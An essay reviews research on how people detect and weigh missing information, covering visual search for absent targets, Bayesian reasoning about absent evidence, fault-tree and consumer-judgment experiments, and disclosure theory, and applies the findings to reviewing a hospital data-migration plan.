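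People don't know their own d, so they have to rely on a belief about it. In *Confidence in absence as confidence in counterfactual visibility*, Schipper and Mazor separated the two by asking 214 people to detect a letter in flickering visual noise, with the display sometimes large and sometimes small. The small letters were slightly easier to detect, but far more people believed the reverse. People were more confident with the small displays when they correctly reported a letter (0.83 against 0.80 on a scale from 0 to 1), but more confident with the large ones when they correctly reported that there was no letter (0.78 against 0.76). These differences are small, but they go in opposite directions, as they should if confidence in an absence depends on how visible people think the letter would have been.

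Such beliefs do not have to come from practice at the task. Mazor describes an experiment with Stephen Fleming in which people looked for a red dot. On the first trial, people quickly reported that there was no red dot if all the dots were blue, however many there were. They took longer if the display also contained red squares, and longer still if it contained more items. They seem to have known in advance that a red dot would stand out among blue dots alone, but not when there were also red squares.

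This self-knowledge has gaps. People who look for a mirror-image N among ordinary Ns keep checking letter by letter when there is none, although one would have caught their eye immediately. In *Excessive Searching in Visual Search*, Hunt, Nowakowska and colleagues tested how well people adjust to harder searches for a slanted line. They found no relationship between how much longer people searched before giving up and one measure of how findable the line was. But Mazor cites evidence that the time people take to find a target usually tracks the time they take to give up on one. So people may commonly make the inference but sometimes use a badly wrong value of d.

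Some philosophers hold that people can see an absence directly. In Farennikova's example, which Mazor discusses, someone comes back to a café table and sees at once that their laptop is gone. Mazor replies that if a waiter were standing in front of the table, the person would not see the laptop but would not have the impression that it was missing, because they would know their view was blocked. So an impression of absence seems to depend on a belief about what one could have seen, even when it feels immediate.

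### Reading a long report

Suppose the hospital's plan is part of a 200-page report, and a reviewer reaches the end without seeing a recovery step. To report the omission, she has to think of recovery and trust that she did not skim past it on page 140. The formula helps only with the second of these, because she cannot apply it unless she has already thought of recovery.

If half of such reports include a recovery step, a reviewer who skims this one and finds no such step, but believes she read it closely, may be 91% sure that the step is absent when she should be only 59% sure. A reviewer who underestimates how closely she read may fail to flag a real omission.

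She may doubt herself further if she trusts the author. If 90% of such reports include a recovery step, then even with d = 0.9 she should be only 53% sure that the step is absent. She would need d = 0.99 to reach 92%. The more basic the step, the more reasonable it is for her to suspect that she overlooked it, at least until she checks again.

Checking a digital document is usually quick. Once she has thought of recovery, she can search the report for "restore" and "roll back" and raise d considerably in a minute or two. It is harder to see what would make her think of recovery in the first place. A document's layout can help both to prompt the thought and to check for what is missing. Mazor notes that a missing J is obvious between I and K, because the reader knows exactly where it should be. A template with an empty box labelled "recovery" works similarly. It is also rather like Treisman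 and Souther's colour displays, where something visible took the place of what was missing. Numbered steps are less useful, because an author who never thought of recovery will number the remaining steps without a gap.

The reviewer also has to decide when to stop looking. In *Quitting thresholds in visual search are impacted by target present detection times*, Becker, Rodriguez and Pontious (2022) point out that people searching outside the laboratory rarely learn what they missed, and suggest that these searchers may decide when to stop based on how long their successful searches take. *Satisfaction of search* (2026) reports evidence that people inspecting naturalistic images stop too early after finding a first target. A reviewer who has caught a wrong copying time in the plan might stop for the same reason, before asking what is missing.

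These parallels with visual search are suggestive at best. Treisman and Souther's students knew their target and had at most a dozen circles in view, whereas readers see a report one page at a time, and an omitted step has no particular place on any page. A map for lines or colours is plausible, but nobody has proposed one for recovery steps, so the search slopes can't be used to estimate how much harder omissions are to find in a document. Maki's results are closer to the case of a report because her students were reading, although they had read the complete version first. The formula is the most applicable, since it applies equally to smelling, looking and reading, but a reviewer will have to guess the values of p and d.

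There is also some evidence that different kinds of absence involve different processes in the brain. Barnett and Fleming (2026), in *Distinct neural representations of perceptual and numerical absence in the human brain*, recorded brain activity while people reported whether a faint striped pattern was there, and while they worked with numbers that included zero. The activity for the numeral 0 resembled the activity for an empty set of dots. Apart from a brief overlap, neither resembled the activity when people reported no pattern. Neither task involved judging a document, but the result suggests that even if reviewers turn out to miss omissions as often as students miss plain circles, the cause may be different.

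## How much an absence should count as evidence, and how much people let it count

A reviewer who is confident that a document lacks something has to decide how much the gap matters. A missing recovery step is a fault in itself, but it is also evidence about the rest of the hospital's plan, because a planner who forgot recovery may have been careless elsewhere. The strength of this evidence depends on how much more often careless planners omit such a step than careful ones do.

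### The likelihood ratio of an absence

Bayes' rule, the standard rule for revising a probability in the light of evidence, has a simple form when there are two possibilities:

odds after the evidence = odds before × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is the probability of the evidence if the first possibility is true, divided by its probability if the second is true. A ratio of 1 leaves the odds unchanged. For an absence, the calculation uses the share of each group that lacks the feature. Here are two cases with invented percentages:

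| Feature | Share with the feature | Presence | Absence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rare clue | 10% of group A, 2% of group B | Favours A by 5 to 1 | Favours B by 1.09 to 1 |
| Recovery step | 95% of careful plans, 40% of careless ones | Favours careful by 2.4 to 1 | Favours careless by 12 to 1 |

The absence of the rare clue is almost worthless as evidence, because nearly everyone in both groups lacks it. For the recovery step, absence is stronger evidence than presence. Among 100 careful and 100 careless plans, 135 have the step, and 95 of those (70%) are careful. The other 65 lack it, and 60 of those (92%) are careless. A reviewer who credits a plan for having a recovery step but hardly marks it down for lacking one is therefore giving more weight to the weaker evidence.

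Adding the two shares shows whether presence or absence is the stronger evidence. If a is the larger share and b the smaller, the ratio for presence is a/b and the ratio for absence is (1 − b)/(1 − a), which is larger than a/b whenever a + b is more than 100%. The shares for the rare clue add up to 12%, so its presence is the stronger evidence. Those for the recovery step add up to 135%, so its absence is stronger.

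Police line-ups are a real example of the second kind. *The Feature Positive Effect in Legal Decision Making* (Eerland, 2012) describes Wells and Lindsay's (1980) reanalysis of an earlier experiment, in which 84% of witnesses picked out the culprit when he was in the line-up and 60% picked the suspect when he was innocent. An identification therefore favours guilt by only 1.4 to 1 (84/60), while a failure to identify the suspect favours innocence by 2.5 to 1 (40/16). Yet Brandon and Davies had noticed in 1973 that the witnesses who appeared in court were those who had identified the suspect, not those who had failed to.

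In *A Bayesian Approach to Absent Evidence Reasoning*, Stephens (2011) argues that, under plausible assumptions, absence of evidence is evidence of absence, despite the common saying. If a feature is more common in one group, its absence must be more common in the other, so its absence is always some evidence for the other group, even if only by a ratio of 1.09 to 1. For the same reason, presence and absence can't both be evidence for the same conclusion. *Absence of Evidence Is Evidence of Absence*, an essay on the website Read the Sequences, gives the example of Earl Warren, a California politician who testified in 1942 about the supposed threat from Japanese Americans. When a questioner pointed out that there had been no sabotage, Warren called this "the most ominous sign in our whole situation". But if a lack of sabotage were evidence of a plot, sabotage would have to be evidence against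 one.

These ratios assume that the feature really is absent. If a reviewer notices only 90% of recovery steps, she will see none in 14.5% of careful plans and 64% of careless ones. The ratio then falls from 12 to about 4.4. If she skims and notices only 30%, it falls to about 1.2.

### Why attending to presence usually works

McKenzie and Mikkelsen (2007), in *A Bayesian view of covariation assessment*, defend giving more weight to what is present than to what is absent. They point out that the features people have words for are mostly rare. For example, most things are not red, and most people do not have a fever. Presence is therefore usually better evidence than absence, and people who attend to it will usually be right.

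Their main example is judging whether two things go together, such as a gene and a personality trait. People are influenced most by cases where both are present and least by cases where both are absent, and psychologists had usually called this an error. Suppose that 10% of people have the gene and 10% have the trait. If the two are unrelated, 1% of people will have both and 81% will have neither. If the correlation is 0.5, the figures are 5.5% and 85.5%. Finding a person with both favors the correlation over no link by 5.5 to 1, while finding a person with neither favors it by only 1.06 to 1. If the gene and the trait were each present in 90% of people, the two ratios would swap.

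The defence therefore predicts that people should pay more attention to absences when absences are rare. In McKenzie and Mikkelsen's first experiment, 160 students saw profiles of 50 people and learned that an unfamiliar genotype and trait were each present in either 10% or 90% of them. The students then chose whether a person with both or a person with neither was better evidence of a link. When presence was rare, 16% chose the person with neither, and when absence was rare, 39% did. The students adjusted in the right direction, but most still chose the person with both when that was the weaker evidence.

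The second experiment, with 306 students, produced a full reversal, but only with familiar material. Some students judged whether emotional health was related to graduating from high school. When the records had the headings "emotionally healthy" and "graduated", most of them correctly chose the pupil with a "no" under both as the better evidence. Students who judged unfamiliar genotypes and personality types mostly chose the person with a "yes" under both, whichever way round the labels were. McKenzie and Mikkelsen suggest that students with the school records may have translated "did not graduate" into "dropped out", which turns an absence into a presence. An experienced database engineer might do something similar by thinking of a plan without a recovery step as a "one-way move".

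I think the defence is convincing for everyday life, but it fails for expected items in a professional plan. A plan for moving patient records consists mostly of items that careful planners almost always include and careless ones often do, such as a backup and a trial run. The percentage of careful planners who include such an item and the percentage of careless planners who do will usually add up to more than 100%, so its absence is stronger evidence than its presence. A reviewer with the everyday habit of giving more weight to what is present will therefore give the plan too much credit for its ordinary contents and mark it down too little for its gaps. The habit still suits unusual strengths, such as rehearsing a failed move with the night staff. Few planners would think of that, so its presence is impressive and its absence means little.

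### Cards from two decks

To test whether people go further than rarity justifies, an experiment needs presences and absences of known strength. Cherubini, Rusconi and colleagues (2013), in *Missing the dog that failed to bark in the nighttime*, gave 126 students in Milan 18 problems about two decks of 100 cards. A table gave the number of cards in each deck with each letter on them. The students then learned which letters were on a card drawn from one of the decks, and which were not, and had to choose the more likely deck or answer that the two were equally likely. One problem had these numbers:

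| | B | C | D | F |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deck 1 | 2 | 16 | 10 | 10 |
| Deck 2 | 50 | 70 | 94 | 96 |

The card had a B and a C, but no D or F. The letters on the card favour deck 2 by about 109 to 1, since (50 × 70)/(2 × 16) = 109. The missing letters favour deck 1 by about 338 to 1, since (90 × 90)/(6 × 4) = 337.5. Taken together, the letters favour deck 1 by about 3 to 1, so deck 1 is the better answer. D and F are like the expected items in a professional plan, because nearly every card in deck 2 has them.

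In all 18 problems, the present letters pointed to one deck and the absent letters to the other. The students did well when the present letters pointed to the right answer, and badly otherwise.

| Right answer | Students who chose it |
|---|---|
| The deck favoured by the present letters | 62–69% |
| The deck favoured by the absent letters | 26–29% |
| Equally likely | 25–33% |

When the absent letters pointed to the right deck, 54% to 60% of answers were for the other deck. Random guessing among the three answers would pick that deck 33% of the time.

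Giving the card fewer absent letters than present ones, so that the absences might stand out, had no consistent effect. Changing the form of the table made little difference either. One group of 42 saw how many cards had each letter, a second saw how many had it and how many did not, and a third saw only how many did not. The third group had the numbers for the absent letters and would have had to subtract to use the present ones, but they still mostly followed the present letters, so subtraction was not the main difficulty. Few people can multiply four percentages in their heads, so the students were probably using a shortcut, which seems to have started from the letters they could see.

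The students' average confidence was also higher on problems where more of them followed the present letters (a correlation of 0.67), but it was not significantly related to the number of correct answers.

Across the problems, the present and absent letters carried about the same amount of information, so rarity can't justify the Milan students' greater reliance on the present ones, though it could explain it. Letters on cards are unfamiliar material, and McKenzie and Mikkelsen's students also defaulted to treating presence as the better evidence when the material was unfamiliar. The Milan students may have been applying a generally good habit where it didn't apply. If so, reviewers who know how common each item is in good plans should do better than the students, although the card experiments did not test this.

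In *Moderators of the Feature-Positive Effect in Abstract Hypothesis-Evaluation Tasks*, Rusconi and Crippa (2012) compared features that can disappear without a replacement, like the line on Treisman and Souther's circles, with features that can disappear only if another replaces them, like a colour. In three studies, the most common answers followed the clues that were present, whichever type of feature people saw. But the effect was weaker when the features had replacements and people also saw the probabilities of both presence and absence. A hospital equivalent might be a template with a recovery box, together with figures for how often careful and careless planners fill it in.

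### Fingerprints that the police did not find

Criminal cases are closer to document review, because people read a file and form an overall judgment. Eerland and Rassin (2012) gave 188 Dutch law students a file of about 22 pages on a man suspected of assault. A control group read only the file and put the chance of his guilt at 68% on average. The other four groups also read about further police work that had either succeeded or failed.

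| What the police looked for | Average estimate of guilt if they found it | If they did not |
|---|---|---|
| More evidence against the suspect | 84% | 67% |
| Reasons to doubt the case against him | 63% | 71% |

New evidence against the suspect raised the estimate by about 15 points, while a failed search for such evidence lowered it by less than two. Across both kinds of search, however, the difference between finding evidence and not finding it was not quite statistically significant (p = 0.07). Eerland and Rassin also found no sign of the effect in the students' decisions about whether to convict.

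It is hard to tell whether the students were wrong. If searches like these find evidence against 10% of guilty suspects and almost no innocent ones, a failed search should lower an estimate of 68% to about 66%, which is close to what the students said. Fingerprints on clothing may well be a rare clue of this sort. The researchers used other students' ratings to match the strength of the evidence, but those ratings don't measure how often a real search succeeds, and the raters may have had the same bias.

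Another experiment in Eerland's thesis compared present and absent findings more directly. In it, 55 students read about an attack on a barkeeper and estimated the suspect's guilt after each of 32 findings. For example, half of the students might read that the suspect was on the bar's security footage, and the other half that he was not. A present finding moved the estimate by 3.5 points on average, and its absent counterpart moved it by 2.4. The difference was modest, and again nobody knows how large it should have been.

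The evidence on memory is easier to interpret. In *Out of sight, out of mind* (2012), Eerland, Post and colleagues had 63 psychology students read 32 short statements about a case, such as that the suspect's fingerprints were or were not present on the victim. For investigations meant to clear the suspect, students later recalled 39% of the present findings and 20% of the absent ones. For investigations meant to incriminate him, they recalled 29% of each. In both cases, they reported using more of the present findings to reach their decision. They had spent slightly longer reading about absences, so they had not skipped them. In a follow-up with 56 students, reading every statement aloud three times improved recall, but students still remembered fewer of the absent findings than the present ones.

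Eerland also tested whether a warning would help. In the first experiment, with 66 students, some read a one-sentence warning that failing to find evidence can be as informative as finding it. They were more likely to mention an absent finding among their reasons, but their estimates of guilt did not change significantly. In the second, with 69 students and a different case, some read that people tend to underweight absent evidence, with DNA as an example. The average estimate was 38.5% with this warning and 45.6% without it. The lower estimate isn't necessarily more accurate, since such a warning might just make people more lenient.

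In all these experiments, the researchers told people that the letter or fingerprint was absent, so the results don't show whether people would have noticed the absence unprompted.

### Reasonable conclusions from silence

People do treat an absence as evidence when they have a reason to expect something to be present. In an experiment by Jenkins and Schuller (2007), which Eerland describes, people read about a woman who said that a man had drugged and assaulted her. They thought the man less likely to be guilty if a test had found no drugs in her body. The effect disappeared when an expert explained that a negative test does not completely rule out drugging. Eerland takes this as a sign of how easily people discount a negative finding, but it is also roughly consistent with Bayes' rule, because a negative result is weaker evidence if the test often misses drugs.

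Experts may do better still. Cherubini and colleagues cite a 1981 study by Christensen-Szalanski and Bushyhead, which found that doctors seeing real patients had no significant tendency to underestimate absent symptoms as evidence. The researchers cautioned that one symptom may be absent mainly when another is present, so the doctors could have been relying on the present one. Even so, the result is a reason not to assume that professionals will behave like students in card experiments.

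Hsu, Horng and colleagues (2017), in *When Absence of Evidence Is Evidence of Absence*, studied how people learn from events that have not occurred. Such an event may be possible but not have happened yet, or it may never happen. Bayes' rule implies that the absence supports the second explanation more strongly when it would be surprising if the event were possible. People's judgments in two experiments on patterns in data were consistent with this.

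The same reasoning could help someone who reads many plans from one AI model. Suppose she has read five, and none has a recovery step. If a model that sometimes includes the step does so half the time, the chance of five plans in a row without one is 1 in 32, so the evidence favours "this model never includes it" over "this model sometimes does" by 32 to 1. If such a model includes the step only 5% of the time, the chance is 77%, and the ratio is only 1.3 to 1. A reviewer who knows how often to expect the step can therefore learn a good deal from a handful of plans, provided she has thought to keep track of recovery steps.

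## Judging from incomplete descriptions without noticing the gaps

Unlike the students in the card and crime experiments, readers of ordinary descriptions get no list of what is absent. They could still allow for the chance that they have missed a gap, for instance by judging more cautiously. Experiments with risk diagrams and product descriptions mostly find that people don't allow enough for missing information.

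### A car that will not start

A fault tree is a diagram that sorts the possible causes of a failure into branches. Engineers use them to estimate how often a reactor will fail, and forgetting a branch can be serious. *Facts vs. Fears* (Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein, 1980) gives the example of the Browns Ferry nuclear plant in Alabama, where one fire damaged all five emergency cooling systems because nobody had kept their control cables apart.

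In 1978 the same three psychologists tested whether people notice when a branch is missing from a tree of reasons a car might not start. The full tree had six named branches (battery, starting system, fuel system, ignition system, engine and mischief) and a seventh for "all other problems". Students imagined 100 occasions when a car failed to start and divided them among the branches. Some students saw the full tree, and others saw it with three of the named branches removed. The psychologists warned all the students that the named branches probably didn't cover every possibility.

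Removing a branch from a diagram doesn't make ignition faults any rarer, so people should have assigned the failures from the missing branches to "all other problems". They assigned very few of them there. The table gives the average share that each group assigned to that category. The column for complete neglect, calculated from the full-tree answers, gives the share that people would assign if they forgot the removed causes entirely and kept everything else in proportion.

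| Group and removed branches | Full tree | Pruned tree, complete neglect | Pruned tree, actual answer | Pruned tree, full allowance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Students: starting, ignition, mischief | 7.8% | 12.8% | 14.0% | 46.8% |
| Students: battery, fuel, engine | 7.8% | 16.7% | 22.7% | 61.1% |
| Mechanics: starting, ignition, mischief | 6.0% | 9.7% | 21.5% | 44.1% |

The first group of students answered almost exactly as if starters, ignition systems and vandals did not exist. This is an error regardless of how often cars really fail, because the two versions of the tree describe the same cars and the answers should agree.

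Experience seems to have helped the mechanics, who had about 15 years of it on average. Their answer was about a third of the way from ignoring the missing branches completely to allowing for them fully, compared with about 4% of the way for the students who saw the same pruned tree. The mechanics still gave "all other problems" only about half of what it should have had. Slovic and colleagues describe them as almost as insensitive to the missing branches as the students, which is stronger than these figures support. The comparison is rough, though, because only 13 mechanics saw the full tree and 16 the pruned one.

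A second study with the car repeated the result, and people who saw a pruned tree also thought a car was less likely to fail to start in the first place. If the hospital's plan lists three ways the move could go wrong and leaves out a fourth, a reviewer may therefore underestimate the fourth and think the whole move safer than it is.

### Why the listed causes absorb the rest

Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein attributed their result to availability, the habit of judging how likely something is by how easily examples come to mind. A branch labelled "ignition system" makes people think of worn spark plugs, but "all other problems" brings few examples to mind.

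Hirt and Castellan proposed a different explanation in 1988. The boundaries between branches are vague, so people who see no ignition branch may remember ignition faults but put them under a neighbouring branch, such as the battery. A third possibility is that people trust whoever drew the tree to have included the main causes.

The students' answers offer some evidence on the first two explanations. When the starting and ignition branches were missing, the battery's share rose from 26.4% to 43.2%, the fuel system's from 19.3% to 30.9% and the engine's from 7.6% to 11.6%. All three grew by a factor of 1.5 to 1.7. If students had refiled electrical faults under the battery, its share should have grown much more than the fuel system's. Forgetting is therefore the better explanation here. In the other pruned tree, where the battery was missing, the ignition system's share grew by a factor of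 2.4 and mischief's by only 1.4, which looks more like refiling.

Russo and Kolzow (1994), in *Where Is the Fault in Fault Trees?*, tested all three explanations. They varied how believable the story behind the tree was, and separately asked people to come up with causes and to sort causes into branches. They concluded that availability broadly threatens estimates of likelihood and that vague categories sometimes add to the problem.

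Tversky and Koehler built a general theory around this kind of result in *Support Theory* (1994). On their account, people judge descriptions of events, and each description A has some amount of support, s(A), which is the strength of the evidence that comes to mind for it. The judged probability of A rather than B is

P(A rather than B) = s(A) / (s(A) + s(B))

The central claim concerns a broad description A that covers separate possibilities A₁ and A₂:

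s(A) ≤ s(A₁) + s(A₂)

According to support theory, a category has at most as much support as its parts have when they are named. Tversky and Koehler asked students for the probability that a randomly chosen death was due to natural causes, and the average answer was 58%. Other students judged the parts separately and gave 22% for heart disease, 18% for cancer and 33% for other natural causes, for a total of 73%. The theory attributes this difference to two effects of naming a part: it can remind people of something they had forgotten, and it can make something they had remembered seem more important.

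"All other problems" is a broad description of this kind. If we treat the percentages from the full car tree as measures of support, the starting, ignition and mischief branches had a total of 39 units when the tree named them. They added less than one unit to "all other problems" when the tree left them unnamed within that category.

Naming parts can also lower the judged probability of the whole. Sloman and colleagues found in 2004 that people thought death from disease less likely when the question mentioned a few uncommon examples, such as pneumonia and cirrhosis, before "any other disease". The uncommon examples seem to have drawn attention away from more common ones. A plan that ends its list of risks with two trivial ones and "other issues" could similarly lead readers to underestimate the overall risk.

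### Products with attributes missing

Sanbonmatsu, Kardes and other consumer psychologists have studied the same failure in judgments of quality. Participants read a few good things about a product and rated it. The researchers wanted to know whether they would moderate their ratings because they knew so little.

A simple averaging model makes the expected adjustment explicit. Suppose a person starts from a neutral opinion of 0 with weight w₀, which stands for everything she doesn't know, and then learns attributes with values v and weights w:

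rating = (w₀ × 0 + w₁v₁ + w₂v₂ + …) / (w₀ + w₁ + w₂ + …)

Suppose the unknown part has a weight w₀ of 3, and each known attribute has a value of +3 and a weight of 1. Three good attributes give a rating of 9/6 = 1.5, and nine give 27/12 = 2.25. The rating rises because the unknown part counts for less as more attributes are known. Someone who forgets the unknown part in effect sets w₀ to zero, so she rates the product +3 in both cases.

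People often judge an incomplete description almost as if it were complete. *Overestimating the Importance of the Given Information in Multiattribute Consumer Judgment* (Sanbonmatsu, Kardes and colleagues, 2003) summarises a 1992 experiment in which people read either a few or many favourable facts about a camera. Those with little or moderate knowledge of cameras gave similar ratings, with similar confidence, in both cases. Their judgments became more moderate only when something made them aware that important facts were missing.

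The 2003 experiments tested one explanation, that people judge what matters by what a description mentions. In the first, 171 students read four comments about a bicycle. Some read about its cornering, comfort, frame and styling, and the others about its components, warranty, weight and ride. The researchers then took the comments away and asked the students to list the four to eight features that matter most in any bicycle. The table shows how many of the features each student listed came from the comments they had read and how many came from the other set.

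| Knowledge of bicycles | Students | From the version they read | From the other version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 91 | 2.31 | 1.00 |
| Moderate | 62 | 2.18 | 1.42 |
| High | 18 | 2.22 | 1.78 |

The experts mentioned about as many of the described features as everyone else, but more of the features their version left out, as we would expect if expertise helps by supplying a list from memory. The evidence is thin, though, because the experts' advantage came mainly from the few who had read unfavourable comments. Those who had read favourable ones listed 2.38 features from their own version and 1.25 from the other, which is not very different from the novices. The favourable case is more relevant to AI-written plans, which usually make a good first impression, but only a handful of experts were in that group.

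### Comparison and prompts

In the second experiment, 83 students read about a car with three good attributes. Some saw only this car, while others also saw a second car, whose description covered six good attributes that the first description lacked. On a scale from −4 to +4, the first car's average rating was 1.29 when students saw it alone and 0.66 when they saw both cars. Only the students who saw the first car alone treated its three attributes as more important than the other six, and a statistical analysis suggested that this difference accounted for much of the gap in ratings.

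The rival car's description may have helped students notice what the first one left out. But it also listed more good points, so the first car may have looked worse by contrast. Sanbonmatsu and colleagues accept that this contrast could have contributed. A comparison can expose a gap only if the other description fills it, so comparing two AI outputs won't help raters notice an omission common to both.

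The third experiment resembles the fault tree study. Before rating a car with three known attributes, 98 business students divided 100 points among attributes according to their importance. Some students' lists had nine attributes and others' had only the three known ones, but every list also included "all other attributes".

| | Nine attributes listed | Three attributes listed |
|---|---|---|
| Points for the three known attributes | 34.7 | 80.8 |
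| Rating of the car (−4 to +4) | 0.31 | 1.65 |

Students with the short list thus left about 19 points for everything it didn't mention, whereas the longer list implies about 65. They also viewed the car much more favourably. Going through a fuller list first seems to be a strong remedy, at least when someone has already written one.

These results are stronger evidence about extreme ratings than about confidence. Students who saw the car alone, or who had the short list, were slightly more confident than the others, but neither difference was statistically significant. It is also hard to know what the right rating would have been, because the car was imaginary. A lower rating is better only in the sense that it takes account of how little the student knew.

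*The influence of positive affect on sensitivity to important omissions* reports four newer experiments, two of which used a similar prompt. In one, students read about a holiday in Cancun with a four-star hotel, an ocean view, internet access and a fitness room. Students who first rated four unmentioned attributes as well as the mentioned ones were 1.2 points less interested in going, on a seven-point scale, and wanted more information. Without this prompt, students in a neutral mood mostly repeated what they had read. Only 5 of the 33 who explained their choice raised a concern or asked about something missing, such as whether the price included food.

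In the same experiment, 13 of 30 students in a good mood raised such points. The researchers had created the mood by having them think of associations for pleasant words such as "kittens". Good moods had a similar effect in all four experiments, which is surprising because *The influence of positive affect on sensitivity to important omissions* also reviews much research linking good moods to more superficial thinking. One team ran all four experiments, so it is too early to rely on good moods to help reviewers notice omissions.

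In a pilot study for the fourth experiment, people received facts about a restaurant one at a time, most important first, and said after each whether they wanted more. After five facts, 60% still did. In the main experiment, other people read either 13 facts or five of the less important ones and decided whether to book a dinner there for their boss and a client. People in a neutral mood who read only five were about as willing to choose the restaurant as people in a good mood who read all 13. It seems that people can tell that five facts are too few when asked, but often don't consider the question on their own.

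### Feeling well enough informed

Gehlbach, Robinson and Fletcher tested this feeling directly in *The illusion of information adequacy* (2024). Their 1,261 participants read about a school whose water supply was running out and had to decide whether it should merge with another school. One group read arguments on both sides. The other groups read only about half the material, with arguments mainly for the merger or mainly against it. These groups considered their information about as adequate, and themselves about as competent to decide, as the fully informed group did. Their recommendations depended heavily on which half they had read, yet they tended to believe most other people would decide as they had.

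This result is more worrying than a generous rating of a car. A reader who feels poorly informed can look for more information, but these readers had no such warning. Each group's article was coherent, and nothing in it showed that the other arguments were missing.

Learning about a subject helps people notice gaps, but the benefit may not last long. In *The benefits of deciding now and not later*, Hernandez, Costa Filho and colleagues (2023) gave two groups of students a short guide to eight features that matter in an air conditioner. A third group never saw the guide. The students were shown two models, whose descriptions covered four different features, and could either choose one or wait and collect more information. One of the groups that read the guide decided at once, and the other decided a week later.

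| | Decided at once | Decided a week later | Never saw the guide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Points out of 100 for features not described | 20.2 | 14.2 | 14.8 |
| Confidence (1 to 9) | 5.18 | 6.87 | 5.80 |
| Put off the decision | 49% | 30% | 46% |

After a week, students who had read the guide gave no more weight to the missing features than those who had never read it, but they were considerably more confident. They had apparently forgotten the features but remembered learning about them. A similar experiment with cable television plans also found less attention to missing features and more confidence after a week. Around half of the students in the delayed groups never came back, so those who did may have been unusually keen to choose something. Still, a hospital manager who took a course on database migration last year should probably look at the course checklist again before she reviews the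 plan.

Reading the guide just beforehand made the students more aware of the missing features, but they still gave those features only a fifth of the weight. The guide implied a much higher weight, since it had named eight important features and the descriptions included none of them.

Pfeiffer, Deval and colleagues (2014), in *Effects of Construal Level on Omission Detection and Multiattribute Evaluation*, found that people notice omissions more often when they judge something that will happen soon and when they think in concrete terms. A reviewer who pictures the night staff carrying out a migration at four on Sunday morning may be more likely to notice that the plan has no recovery step than one who thinks about "the migration project" next spring.

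People who notice a gap are not always cautious, because they can fill it with a guess. Hernandez and colleagues describe a 1991 experiment that gave people favourable facts about a bicycle's ride and handling but nothing about its durability. People who judged its durability a week later rated it higher, and more confidently, than people who judged it straight away. Those who waited remembered less of the description and did not realise that it had never mentioned durability.

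Kardes, Posavac and Gaffney (2026) argue in *Consumer inference and the illusion of knowledge* that people who detect an omission often infer what the missing information would have been. The inference feels like knowledge, reduces their uncertainty and makes them readier to choose. If no plausible inference comes to mind, they are more likely to avoid the decision by postponing it, leaving it to someone else or accepting a default. On this account, a reviewer who notices that the hospital plan doesn't mention recovery may still approve it if she can easily imagine the database team having a standard procedure. She would be more likely to ask about it if she had no idea what the team would do. Disclosure experiments address more directly what people infer about an author who left something out.

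### Thinking of an item and recognising it

A prompt or a full list works because people no longer have to think of the missing items themselves, which is the hardest part of the task. Some experiments measure how hard this is by asking people to write down everything relevant to a decision and then showing them a longer list.

In *Generating Objectives* (2008), Bond, Carlson and Keeney studied decisions that mattered to the participants, such as choosing an internship. People first listed their own objectives, then ticked the ones that applied to them on a master list. In three studies, they left out nearly half of the objectives they later recognised as relevant, and they rated these as almost as important as the ones they had listed. Lack of expertise can't explain the omissions, because these were the participants' own aims.

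Gettys, Pliske and colleagues found something similar in 1987 when they asked people for solutions to practical problems, including a shortage of parking at their university. The researchers pooled everyone's suggestions and compared individual lists with the pool. Individual lists lacked many of the good solutions, but people thought their lists were more complete than they were.

The listing experiments probably exaggerate the problem somewhat. Ticking a box is easy, and an item may look important because it is on a list, just as a bicycle's warranty seemed more important to students who had read about it. Some of the objectives that Bond and colleagues' participants ticked might not have influenced their decisions. This objection applies less to the pooled solutions, because their quality didn't depend on whether the person who had missed them liked them afterwards.

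Recognition is easier because the reviewer doesn't have to think of the item herself. When a list includes "restore the old system if the move fails", she only has to decide whether that matters, and she can draw on everything she knows about failed migrations. Let c be the chance that she thinks of the item without a list, and r the chance that she recognises its importance once she has it in mind. Her chance of catching the omission is c × r without a list and r with one. If c is 0.5, roughly the figure for people's own objectives, and r is 0.95, a list raises her chance from about 48% to 95%. The difference grows when several things are missing. If she has an independent chance of 0.5 of thinking of each of six items, her chance of thinking of all six is 1 in 64.

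The document in front of her may also lower c. What someone has just read affects what comes to mind, so a plan about copying tables prompts more thoughts about tables. Sanbonmatsu and colleagues cite memory research suggesting that a partial list can make the remaining items harder to recall. A long, well-organised plan could therefore make an omission harder to notice than a short one would, although none of these experiments tested that with plans.

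For this reason, a reviewer may do better to write down what she expects before she reads the plan, when it can't yet influence her. Sanbonmatsu and colleagues recommend settling on criteria in advance, but in their experiment the researchers supplied the list, and a list written from memory will have gaps. In a later paper, *Improving the Generation of Decision Objectives* (2010), Bond and colleagues found that people listed more objectives when they had category names to work from, or when the researchers warned them that important objectives were missing and challenged them to add more. Examples of objectives helped less.

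Several people can also make lists separately and combine them. If each person independently has a 50% chance of thinking of the recovery step, a combined list from two people will include it 75% of the time, and one from three people 87.5%. The gain is probably smaller in practice, because colleagues with the same training tend to forget the same things. A database engineer and a night nurse would probably make a better pair than two database engineers.

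## What people infer when an author chooses what to leave out

In the product experiments, the researchers chose which facts to remove, so readers could learn nothing about the product from a gap. When sellers choose what to leave out, the omission can be a clue. Economists have argued that if readers made full use of this clue, authors would reveal almost everything.

### Why silence should unravel

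Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each published a version of this argument in 1981. Suppose products come in five equally common quality grades, from 1 (worst) to 5 (best). Each seller knows their product's grade and can either prove it at no cost or stay silent, but can't lie about it. Every seller wants buyers to rate their product as highly as possible.

If every seller stayed silent, buyers' best guess would be the average grade, 3. Sellers with a 4 or a 5 would then gain by proving it. Once they do, only sellers with grades 1 to 3 are still silent, so the best guess about a silent seller falls to 2, and the process repeats.

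| Grades still silent | Best guess about a silent seller | Grades that gain by disclosing |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 5 | 3 | 4 and 5 |
| 1 to 3 | 2 | 3 |
| 1 and 2 | 1.5 | 2 |
| 1 | 1 | None |

In the end only the worst sellers are silent, and buyers are right to assume the worst about them. Economists call this process unravelling.

Full disclosure depends on buyers lowering their guess about silent sellers at each step. If buyers treat silence as average and always guess grade 3, sellers with grades 4 and 5 still disclose, and those with grade 3 get the same rating either way. Sellers with grades 1 and 2 stay silent, and buyers overrate grade 1 by two grades and grade 2 by one.

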